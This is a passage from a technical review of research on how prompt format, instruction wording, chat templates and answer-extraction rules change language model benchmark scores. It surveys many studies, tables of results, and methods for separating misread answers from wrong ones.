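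The spread can also understate how sensitive a model is to format. Two formats might both score 70 percent while failing on different questions. In the extreme case they share no failures, so 60 questions out of 100 switch between right and wrong while the spread is zero. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that one wording is rarely the best or the worst for every example. The match between a particular wording and a particular example accounted for 54 percent of the variability on individual examples, and for more than 70 percent on some tasks. The format with the highest average score may therefore be the wrong one for a given question.

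### Rewording the instruction, 2024

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of instructions, which FormatSpread had kept fixed. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand, which left roughly 200 valid paraphrases per task. They also included 14 tasks with paraphrases written by people, so the study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million answers. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28 percent and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 percent.

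The rankings also changed. On one task, T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, came first of eleven under one paraphrase and ninth under another. This example calls for some caution, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the two paraphrases that disagreed most. A task like this has about 175 paraphrases, which make more than 15,000 pairs, and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions, so chance could have contributed a lot to the difference. Their statistics on the whole set are better evidence. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, agreement among all the paraphrases ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten simple language tasks. Differences between paraphrases were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks.

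The same study found a real case like that of models A and B. On a set of simple language tasks, models built on LLaMA matched those built on Google's T5 when each had its best instruction. Averaged over all instructions, the LLaMA models scored lower because they did poorly on many of the paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues don't call either comparison the correct one. A developer who will tune a prompt for one product should look at a model's score with its best instruction, while one who wants a model for a wide range of users should look at how consistent its scores are across instructions.

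*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) focuses on how badly a model does with its worst wording. It rewrote each request in a standard set ten times, giving eleven versions, and had an evaluator estimate the chance that a model's reply beat a reference model's. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap between the best and worst versions was 45.48 points, with the worst at 9.38 percent. The calculation picks the best and worst versions separately for each request and then averages, so these figures are not the scores of two fixed prompts. A user would get 9.38 percent only by using the worst of the eleven wordings for every request. The calculation also picks extremes from single replies, where chance has the most influence. The result is informative as a worst case for one request, but it isn't comparable to a 76-point gap in accuracy over 1,000 questions. According to Sadrieh,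 the variation between wordings was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat than for the 7-billion one.

### Does the spread shrink as models improve?

Those models are all obsolete, but newer ones are also sensitive to format. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between the solved examples in a prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols, and used each model's own chat template. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the character, they could rank any of the three models first. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter one but was no steadier. On a test of common-sense questions, its scores varied by 40 points, compared with 29 for the smaller model.

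GPT-4o had the widest MMLU spread, about 46 points, from 78.6 percent with "@" to 33.0 percent with a question mark. Its average over the 30 characters was 69.3, with a standard deviation of 8.8. These figures imply that the question mark alone produced more than half of the variance, so GPT-4o was fairly steady except with one or a few characters that sharply lowered its score. Hardly anyone would separate examples with a question mark, so the 46-point spread is a poor guide to ordinary use. But it does show that a strong model can fail on an unexpected character, and a tester who tried only five characters would probably have missed this failure.

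A broader comparison points the other way. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, ranked 50 open models by how much a trivial change of template alters the way they combine the words of a question. Take the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner. Let v be the log-odds that the model gives to the right answer when only certain words are visible and the rest are masked. The interaction between the two words is

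I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

A pair of words can have an effect beyond what each word contributes alone. Qin and colleagues calculated such effects for every group of words, kept the large ones, made a minor change to the template, such as writing "Answers" in capitals, and calculated them again. Their sensitivity score is the average relative change in these effects. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models. Including solved examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. Models that route each token through only some of their parts were more sensitive than those that use the whole network every time.

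This fits with FormatSpread, which found that size and tuning do not remove the spread but did not rule out that they reduce it. The two quantities are different, however. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the large interactions changed substantially, and a user who gets the same answer is no worse off. The score therefore does not count wrong answers, though it may be an early sign of trouble.

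StateBench, a test that the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026, shows how much layout still matters for small models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes the test. Each problem gives some variables their starting values, applies a series of updates and asks for the final values. At the easiest level, every update repeats a variable's first value, so the model only has to recall what it read. At the hardest level, variables swap values. Every problem comes in six versions with the same underlying structure, including computer code, spreadsheet edits, painted cubes and the style of RULER, an established test of long texts.

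On the easiest level, small models scored near the ceiling when problems were written in the RULER style and near chance (20 percent, with five options) when the same problems were written as spreadsheet edits. Supporters of the hidden-ability view can rightly say that the models could recall a value, but for someone deciding whether to use such a model for spreadsheet work, the useful fact is that they couldn't do it in that format. The gap was smaller for models with 7 billion parameters, though they also did better on long problems in the RULER style.

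Ai2's main chart for these models shows each one's best score across the six layouts, which is the lower-bound method from the previous section. On the hardest level, even the best scores were at chance, so none of the six layouts revealed an ability there. The results for frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, are evidence about length and difficulty, not layout. These models did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones they fell to chance when the problems reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

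For strong commercial models the widest comparison is from Meta. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests in ways that preserve the right answer. "Padding" puts extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt. "Word damage" covers typos, split or merged words and the like. The figures are the gaps between the best and worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the six tests:

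| Model | Padding | Paraphrase | Word damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 1.6 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.5 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones. The table supports this for word damage, where GPT-5 lost as much as an 8-billion-parameter Llama. But padding, the only one of the three changes that leaves every word intact, moved the two commercial models' scores by 1.6 and 3.3 points, against 21.6 for the small Llama. Although the 4-billion Qwen beat the 8-billion one, stronger models seem to have become much less sensitive to layout, while misspelt text still lowers their scores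 by several points.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate that changes to the prompt account for more than a quarter of the variation in the commercial models' right and wrong answers, and for about half in most of the open models. They ran each prompt once, so the estimate includes any randomness in the model's replies, and they present it as an upper limit. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy but barely reduced the drop caused by the three most harmful kinds of word damage, which went from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

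Part of any drop in format sensitivity may simply reflect scores with little room to vary. A model that averages 98 percent over ten formats can't vary much, and a model that always guesses won't either. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) had three models calculate the flows in an electrical grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the three, was also the most sensitive in relative terms, with a change of format raising its average error by 73 percent. The change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's error by 13 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed by more than a fifth in at least 90 percent of cases whatever the format. Sensitivity should be greatest on tasks that a model can just about do, and those tasks get harder as models improve, so a model whose scores vary little on an old test may still vary more on harder tasks.

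Recent models also have sudden failures like GPT-4o's. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested several models on legal classification tasks, using a standard prompt with solved examples. On five tasks GPT-5.4 scored between 36 and 67 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 87 percent on all of them. On one task GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7 percent of the time. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered "yes" 45.5 percent of the time, close to the correct share of about half. The paper rightly does not treat the low scores as a limit on what GPT-5.4 can do, but a law firm using the standard prompt would have got those same scores.

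*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested how well models follow long sets of rules. With 40 rules or more, most models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text score when the rules were written as prose or as a table. Gemini Flash dropped by up to 18 points. Its replies often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like hidden reasoning about the rules. An average over all the models would have obscured this failure. A model with a high score can still be sensitive to format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored within a point of each other on hard mathematics problems, but their scores diverged sharply when they had to answer in a fixed structure.

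For models from 2025 and 2026, an ordinary change in layout now typically lowers scores only slightly, and the case for calling format sensitivity a weakness depends increasingly on rare, large failures that no one can predict from a model's average score. This claim is narrower than the one made in 2023, but it still matters to anyone who puts a model into a product without testing the exact prompt.

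### Attempts to remove the sensitivity

Some remedies leave the model unchanged. Su and colleagues found that stating in the prompt which character separates the examples made models steadier, and it raised Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. Another remedy, contextual calibration, first gives the model a placeholder such as "N/A" instead of a question. If the model still leans toward "yes", the lean must come from the prompt, and the software corrects for it in later answers. A third approach asks the question in several wordings and combines the replies. Sadrieh objects that users must repeat the extra work for each new task or question, and that the sensitivity returns as soon as they stop.

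Choosing a better prompt may make results steadier as well as more accurate. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that those with higher average performance also varied less when the style changed, though the ceiling effect may again explain some of that link. The paper's method reduced the variance by 40.7 percent without lowering average performance.

The other route is to train the model on many formats. In 2025, Seleznyov and colleagues compared five methods on eight models and 52 tasks. They focused on small changes, such as different separators, and mostly on methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) studied training, with larger changes in wording and structure. They trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from types of task not used in training.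 Two of the models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and two had 8 billion. They scored the outputs with Rouge-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely an output matches a reference answer.

Training on many templates instead of one helped the small models most on the templates where they scored lowest. On its worst template, Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.210 to 0.363, and Qwen3 0.6B rose from 0.308 to 0.449. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained little, and several of the training methods lowered its score on its worst template. After every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 percent of performance. The templates sometimes call for different answer words, so part of that gap may come from differences in their difficulty rather than from the models.

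The simplest method, using only one template in each batch of training examples, was also the most reliable. A training step calculates how to change each weight for every example, then averages those changes over the batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated the changes separately for each template and found that the templates pushed 57 to 64 percent of the weights in opposite directions. Mixing templates in one batch therefore cancels part of what the model would have learned from each.

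Two more elaborate methods add a penalty to training. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to two wordings of the same request. CoIN pulls together the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts and pushes apart its representations of prompts that look alike but mean different things. Neither reliably beat the simple method. CoIN grouped equivalent prompts very well when the measurement included the answers, as training does. Most of the effect disappeared when the measurement used only the prompt, which is all a model has when someone uses it. PPCL made the outputs of the Llama models more consistent on familiar tasks, but not on new ones.

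Sadrieh's thesis, made public in October 2026, addresses the cancelling with two methods. Prompt-TIES computes a separate nudge for each template, discards the small ones, finds the direction most of the others share, and averages only the nudges in that direction. Prompt-DARE discards nudges at random and enlarges the rest before taking the majority direction. Both methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy, in models where all the weights were trained. In the experiments with Štefánik, only the two small models were trained this way, because training all the weights of the larger ones costs more. The simpler methods still gave the highest average accuracy, so a developer may have to choose between higher accuracy and lower variance.

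Training on the troublesome format can produce much larger gains. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) reports on a decision model with 1.88 billion parameters that answered questions about a maze. When the maze was given as JSON, a common data format, the model scored 37.3 percent, close to the 39.4 percent expected from guessing. It later reached 93.6 percent, evidently after training on generated questions of the same kind. Its score on mazes described in prose rose almost as much, from 42.0 to 94.2 percent, so the training probably taught it the task as well as the layout. Developers can train a model this way on any format they think of in advance, but this doesn't protect against formats they don't anticipate.

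## The view that much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

A third group of researchers argues that a model's score can drop even when its answers are no worse. People who think a bad format hides ability and people who call the sensitivity a weakness both take a lower score to mean that the model answered worse. Suppose a model chooses the same options under two prompts and gets 80 of 100 questions right each time. Under one prompt it replies "B", and under the other it often replies "I'd go with the second option". A search pattern that looks for a single letter finds all 80 right answers in the first set of replies and perhaps 30 in the second, so the reported scores are 80 and 30 percent.

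Let a be the share of questions that the model really answers correctly, r the share of those right answers that the grader recognises, and f the share of all other replies that the grader credits by mistake. Then

measured accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·f

A change of format can move any of the three. In the example, a stays at 0.8 while r falls from 1 to 0.375.

### Replacing the scoring rule with a judge

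In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) scored models on the same questions and prompts with both conventional rules and an LLM judge. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six tests, each with 12 prompts. On the three multiple-choice tests, the prompts differed in their instructions, in whether letters or numbers labelled the options, and in the answer format they requested.

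The conventional rule for multiple choice was log-likelihood scoring, which was used only on the open models. For NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, the rule counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got half marks when the reference answer was "50 years". For MATH, which has competition problems, a program extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and classified the two answers as matching or not.

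The largest change was in Gemma 2's results on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Under log-likelihood scoring its accuracy ran from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts. Under the judge the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with so small a deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5, so 1.7 is probably meant.) Rankings became steadier too. The table shows how well the order of the models under one prompt agreed with the order under another, where 1 means the same order every time:

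| Test | Models ranked | Conventional rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH the judge made no difference, and Hua and colleagues conclude that a well-built scoring rule can be as stable as a judge. The MATH prompts also differed less than the others, mainly in labels such as "Problem" or "Task", and included solved examples that showed the expected form. Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, had a standard deviation of 14 points under the conventional rule and 1.8 under the judge, so newer models don't explain the stability. Its average accuracy rose from 37 to 56 percent under the judge.

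The experiment is strong evidence against one particular practice, which is using log-likelihood scoring with prompts that ask for other words before the option. Five of the 12 multiple-choice prompts ask for such an opening, for example "I have chosen option". Log-likelihood scoring puts each option directly after the prompt, where a model that follows those instructions would not write it. Few careful testers would combine the two. The comparison also changes more than the scoring rule, because the model writes out a reply for the judge but writes nothing under log-likelihood scoring. The multiple-choice prompts had no solved examples, whereas FormatSpread's had them throughout. Hua and colleagues did not regrade the FormatSpread runs, so their result doesn't show how much of the 76-point gap came from scoring.

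### The first token and the written answer

When the options are single letters, log-likelihood scoring uses only the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this once made sense because early base models followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were often impossible to interpret. But a chat model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, in which case the probabilities of A, B, C and D describe a reply it would not have written.

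In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a chat model's written answer differs from its most probable first letter. They trained a classifier to read the written replies of six models. On MMLU, the two methods disagreed on 51.4 percent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, and the model scored 41.0 percent on its written answers but 34.9 percent on first tokens. The scores differed by only six points because many of the mismatched answers were wrong under both methods. For Mixtral, the strongest of the six, the methods disagreed on 9 percent of answers and the scores were within half a point of each other.

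Format can change the first token much more than it changes the written answer. Wang and colleagues also asked the models survey questions about public issues, and one prompt included a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C". With that prompt, C was Llama-2-70B-Chat's most probable first letter about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the prompt told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were more evenly distributed. A tester who looked only at first tokens would have concluded that the example had changed the model's opinions.

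Scoring the written answer sometimes gives a lower score than first-token scoring. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so it scored zero on its written answers, while first-token scoring gave it credit for letters it never wrote. The right figure depends on whether the tester wants to know which answers the model could pick out or what a user would receive.

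### Right answers that the rule cannot read

A rule that extracts answers can fail at two stages. It may find no answer in the reply, or it may find a correct answer and mark it wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, separated these failures for 36 open models on 15 tests. They told every model to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer, then compared a pattern-based rule with labels from a large language model. Those labels agreed with human readers 97.5 percent of the time.

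On mathematics, the rule lowered Llama 3 70B's score by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them from replies where the rule found no answer. On multiple choice, it lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 23.8 points, nearly all from answers that it found but did not match to the right option. Qwen3 32B therefore fell almost 18 places in the ranking of 36, while Gemma 3 4B rose about six places though its score hardly changed. The study used one prompt per test, so it doesn't measure format spread, but it shows that r differs greatly between models given the same prompt. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report, describes a similar case on MMLU. Scoring with a search pattern gave Gemma 3 27B 80 percent and Qwen3 32B 79, while human readers of the same answers gave Gemma 80 and Qwen 85.

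A small detail in a scoring rule can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) ran the official scoring code of eight tests on stored replies from five models that accept both images and text. The ScienceQA code accepts only the form "The answer is X", but Llama 3.2 11B usually put the letter in parentheses. Accepting both forms, and counting anything else as wrong, raised the model's score from 44.8 to 74.3 percent on the same replies.

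Scoring code can also credit a model with an answer it did not give. In MMAD, a test about faults in manufactured parts, one question asks whether an object is defective, and a model replied "The object is a nail." The code replaces any reply it cannot parse with the option whose spelling is most similar, here "Yes", which happened to be correct. Pixtral 12B scored 65.6 percent under this rule and 44.4 percent under a rule that marks such replies wrong. The three models that always replied with a clean letter scored the same under both rules.

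Scores can also be unreliable when the code finds a letter in every reply, as the MMAD code did when Hasan and Lwowski tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model listed the options again while it reasoned, so its score depended on which letter the code kept. It scored 78.4 percent with versions of the code that kept the last letter they found and 68.9 percent with versions that kept the first.

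### Measuring accuracy and parseability separately

A reply is parseable if the extraction rule can get an answer out of it. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much parseability and accuracy each vary with format. It gave four instruction-tuned models seven question-answering tests in five "wrappers", which asked for a plain answer, an answer in JSON, labelled fields, labelled fields between explicit delimiters, or some reasoning followed by a final line. With 200 questions per test and five runs of each question, this produced 140,000 replies.

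For each model and test, the Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the format spread across the five wrappers. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same calculation for the share of parseable replies. Averaged over the seven tests, in percentage points:

| Model | Range of accuracy (FSI) | Range of parseability (PSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
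| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with the JSON wrapper because it usually didn't follow the requested format. The wrapper told models not to use markdown, but 85.3 percent of Phi-4's replies began with a markdown code fence, a line of backticks that marks off code. Only 2.8 percent of its replies with this wrapper could be parsed, and 0.7 percent were correct. Qwen2.5 72B almost always followed the requested format, and its accuracy varied by only 2.4 points across wrappers, a range small enough to be chance.

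Accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.825 across all 140 combinations of model, test and wrapper. In a regression that controlled for differences between models, tests and wrappers, each extra point of parseability was associated with 0.82 more points of accuracy. Mehta concludes that many of the score changes depend on whether software can read the output.

That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't establish that the unparseable replies contained right answers. An unparseable reply is scored as wrong, so accuracy can never exceed parseability, and the two would rise and fall together even if every unparseable reply were nonsense. Mehta also stopped all replies after 24 tokens, so many replies under the wrapper that asks for reasoning first could have been cut off before they reached an answer. Parseability therefore doesn't distinguish replies whose answers the rule missed from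 replies that never gave one.

### Placeholders copied in place of answers

The appendix of *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) has a clear example of a missing answer. The paper repeated, on six models, work by Li and colleagues (2026), who had reported that a small network could raise a model's accuracy by choosing which of its layers to skip or repeat for each question. The original prompt asked for only the final answer, "formatted strictly as" a LaTeX box command with the word ANSWER inside it. On 10,000 mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B copied the box with the word ANSWER still in it 43.8 percent of the time.

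Other models failed differently under the same prompt. Westerhoff and colleagues then added one worked example, "What is 1+1?", with a 2 in the box:

| Model | Placeholder copied | No box | Accuracy | Accuracy with the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 0.4% | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2% | 98.2% | 0.5% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 2.4% | 19.4% | 19.2% |

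The example can't teach mathematics, so the gains came from fixing the format of the replies. The improvement Li and colleagues reported also came from fixing the format. It appeared only where their prompt broke the answer format, and one fixed choice of layers for every question did better than their network.

Even the most lenient grader would have had to mark the copied placeholders wrong, because those replies contained no answer. The recovery after one example fits the hidden-ability view better than the scoring view. Qwen3-32B's failures were also replies without an answer. Even with the example, 38.6 percent of its replies had no box because it began to reason and hit the 50-token limit. On the hardest fifth of the questions, raising the limit to 1,024 tokens lifted its accuracy from 5.6 to 37.0 percent.

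Small models seldom copy a whole prompt. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) counted replies that began with at least 40 percent of the prompt. The rate never exceeded 0.52 percent for Qwen3.5 4B or 8.95 percent for Gemma 3n E4B. A placeholder exactly where the answer should go seems much easier to copy by mistake.

### Prompts that don't say what is wanted

Some prompts used in research on format sensitivity never state the task. To test whether a model can tell a positive film review from a negative one, an experimenter may give it a review followed by "All in all, the film was" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", though a natural continuation would be "wonderful" or "a waste of time".

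*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts of this sort with ten that stated the task and the allowed answers. It tested five small models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on three classification tests and four multiple-choice tests. Under the minimal prompts, the models gave the label words probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. Log-likelihood scoring still picks the label with the higher probability, and a slight change in wording can change which label that is.

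On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percent across the minimal prompts and by 2 to 3 percent across the full instructions. Average accuracy rose by only about 3 percent, so the instructions mostly removed the bad results rather than improving the good ones. Two solved examples per class reduced the variation more reliably than instructions did, and combining examples with an instruction-tuned model worked best.

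There were exceptions. On AG News, where the task is to identify the topic of a news story, every model was more accurate with minimal prompts. Llama 3.2 3B also did well on film reviews despite tiny label probabilities, so very small probabilities can still be informative. Pecher and colleagues attribute a large part, but not all, of the reported sensitivity to underspecified prompts.

### Differences that remain after lenient grading

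Hua and colleagues also had three students grade replies from one model on each test, using 50 questions under all 12 prompts. The students agreed closely with the judge. For 73 percent of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. For the other 27 percent, the students marked the model right under some prompts and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, that share was 48 percent. These gains and losses largely cancel out in the average, but whether a user gets a right answer to one of those questions depends on the wording.

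Pecher and colleagues found differences between minimal prompts and full instructions before the model had produced any output. They trained a separate classifier to predict the right answer from the activity in each layer of the model. On film reviews and news topics, the classifier did nearly as well under minimal prompts as under full instructions, so the model had computed the label and only the output went wrong. On multiple-choice tests, the classifier was about 10 percent less accurate under minimal prompts, which a scoring rule applied to the output can't cause.

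Showing a model the answer options changes the task itself. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 tests, with the options shown before they reasoned and with no options. Reasoning models were especially good at using the options to work backwards or eliminate candidates, and some scored far higher with them than on open versions of the same questions. This gap would remain even if a grader read every answer correctly. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), better answer extraction also did not explain why models rank differently in Korean and English, although changing the language alters more than the format.

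### Errors that judges introduce

A low spread under a judge doesn't prove that the judge is accurate. A judge that marked every reply correct would produce no spread, because r and f in the formula would both be 1 and measured accuracy would be 100 percent whatever the model wrote. The evidence from Hua and colleagues therefore depends on their human graders. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between those graders and the judge was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where answers are phrases rather than letters or numbers.

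The choice of judge can also inflate the apparent sensitivity. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own answers on ARC-Challenge, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across the prompts. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The two judges gave nearly identical results for the other six models.

Some judge models grade answers less accurately than a search pattern does. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, JudgeLM 33B, a model built for grading, gave the correct verdict on 65.4 percent of ARC-Challenge answers, compared with 89.0 percent for the pattern and 99.1 percent for Qwen3 14B. Qwen3 14B's accuracy fell to 81.1 percent on SQuAD-v2, where answers come from a passage of text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) likewise found that language models make systematic errors when they extract answers from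 text.

Judges are themselves sensitive to prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two replies under two equivalent sets of instructions. The usual verdict changed on two of ten questions for GPT-4o mini and on three of ten for GPT-4.1 mini. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better reply leaves more room for opinion than checking an answer against a reference. But many practical tests leave similar room, for instance when judges must place a paragraph of medical advice on a scale of urgency.

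*Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* proposes that the model under test answer each question in its own words, without seeing the options, and that a second model judge only whether the answer matches the reference. This removes the option letters and the chance to work backwards from the options, but the result still depends on the second model's ability to recognise the same answer in different words.

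### Telling a misread answer from a wrong one

To separate the two, someone has to read the reply without knowing which answer is correct. Hasan and Lwowski did this for 130 replies to MMAD questions. The reader saw the question, the options and the full reply, but not the correct answer or the score, and recorded which option the model gave as its answer, or that it gave none or several. Two people working independently agreed on 38 of 40 replies, and an LLM judge with the same instructions agreed with the human label on 127 of 130.

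If a reader finds the correct option in a reply that the scoring rule marked wrong, the scoring was wrong. If the reader finds a different option, the model was wrong. If the reader finds no option, the answer is missing, as when the model copies a placeholder. Of 110 replies without a clean letter, only 23 percent committed to an option, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72 percent correct. The students who graded for Hua and colleagues could see the reference answer and had to mark ambiguous replies wrong, so their labels don't separate wrong answers from missing ones.

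The same procedure can test a claim about format. The tester saves a model's replies to the same questions under two formats and gives both sets to blinded readers. Log-likelihood scoring produces no written replies, so a tester who uses it must first have the model write a reply to each prompt. Suppose the scoring rule marks 80 percent of replies correct under the first format and 50 percent under the second. If the readers find 80 and 78 percent correct, the rule's misreading of replies accounts for 28 of the 30 points. If they find 80 and 50, the model did worse under the second format, and the tester needs to count wrong and missing answers separately. To see whether the model can answer the questions with missing answers, the tester can rerun them with a higher token limit or one trivial worked example.

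## Does the chat template raise or lower reasoning accuracy?

A chat template changes only the text around a question, so researchers can measure its effect by asking the same questions with and without it and comparing the scores. Several groups have done this with mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers. Some found that the template raises accuracy and others found that it lowers it, in one case from 38 percent to almost zero. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how developers trained each model and how many tokens the testers let it write.

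### Chat and reasoning models

Developers train an instruction-tuned model on conversations formatted with one template, so a bare question is less familiar to it. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects accuracy. They used models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and extra training in reasoning. The questions came from two American school competitions, AIME 2024 (30 questions) and AMC 2023 (40), and from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The researchers gave each model the questions in three ways: inside its template with instructions for solving a mathematics problem, inside the template alone, and with neither template nor instructions.

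The models did best with the template and the instructions together. Accuracy fell when they received only the bare question, and it fell most for instruction-tuned models. The most informative comparison is between the template alone and the bare question, because the wording is identical in both. One question on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points, and scores from separate runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. To make the results more trustworthy, Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on the two small tests and three on MATH-500. They also let the models write up to 32,768 tokens.

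Older leaderboard corrections are less useful evidence. The 2024 re-run of Gemma 2 showed how much a missing start token can lower a model's scores, but not how much the whole template changes them.

Westerhoff and colleagues got the opposite result in September 2026. They tested six models on 200 questions with and without each model's chat template, using the repaired prompt described in the previous section, which includes a worked example of 1+1. All six models were less accurate with the template. Two of the drops mean little, since Qwen3-8B got only one fewer question right and Qwen2.5-3B four fewer. But Qwen3-32B fell from 40.0 percent to 1.0 percent, and Llama 3.2 3B from 20.5 percent to 2.5 percent. They therefore left the template off in their main experiments.

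The same paper also compared six prompts on 10,000 questions, and there Qwen3-32B got its best score, 51.4 percent, with the template on. The table puts the two tests together:

| Model | 200 questions, no template | 200 questions, template, example in the same turn | 10,000 questions, no template | 10,000 questions, template, example as its own exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 34.8% | 51.4% |
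| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | 22.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 22.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 18.8% |

In the smaller test, a single user turn held both the worked example and the real question. In the larger test, the example was a separate exchange before the real question, in which the user asked for 1+1 and the assistant replied with a boxed 2. Llama 3.2 3B's losses almost disappeared in the larger test, and Qwen3-32B went from a loss to a gain. The wording and the grading program also changed, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of moving the example.

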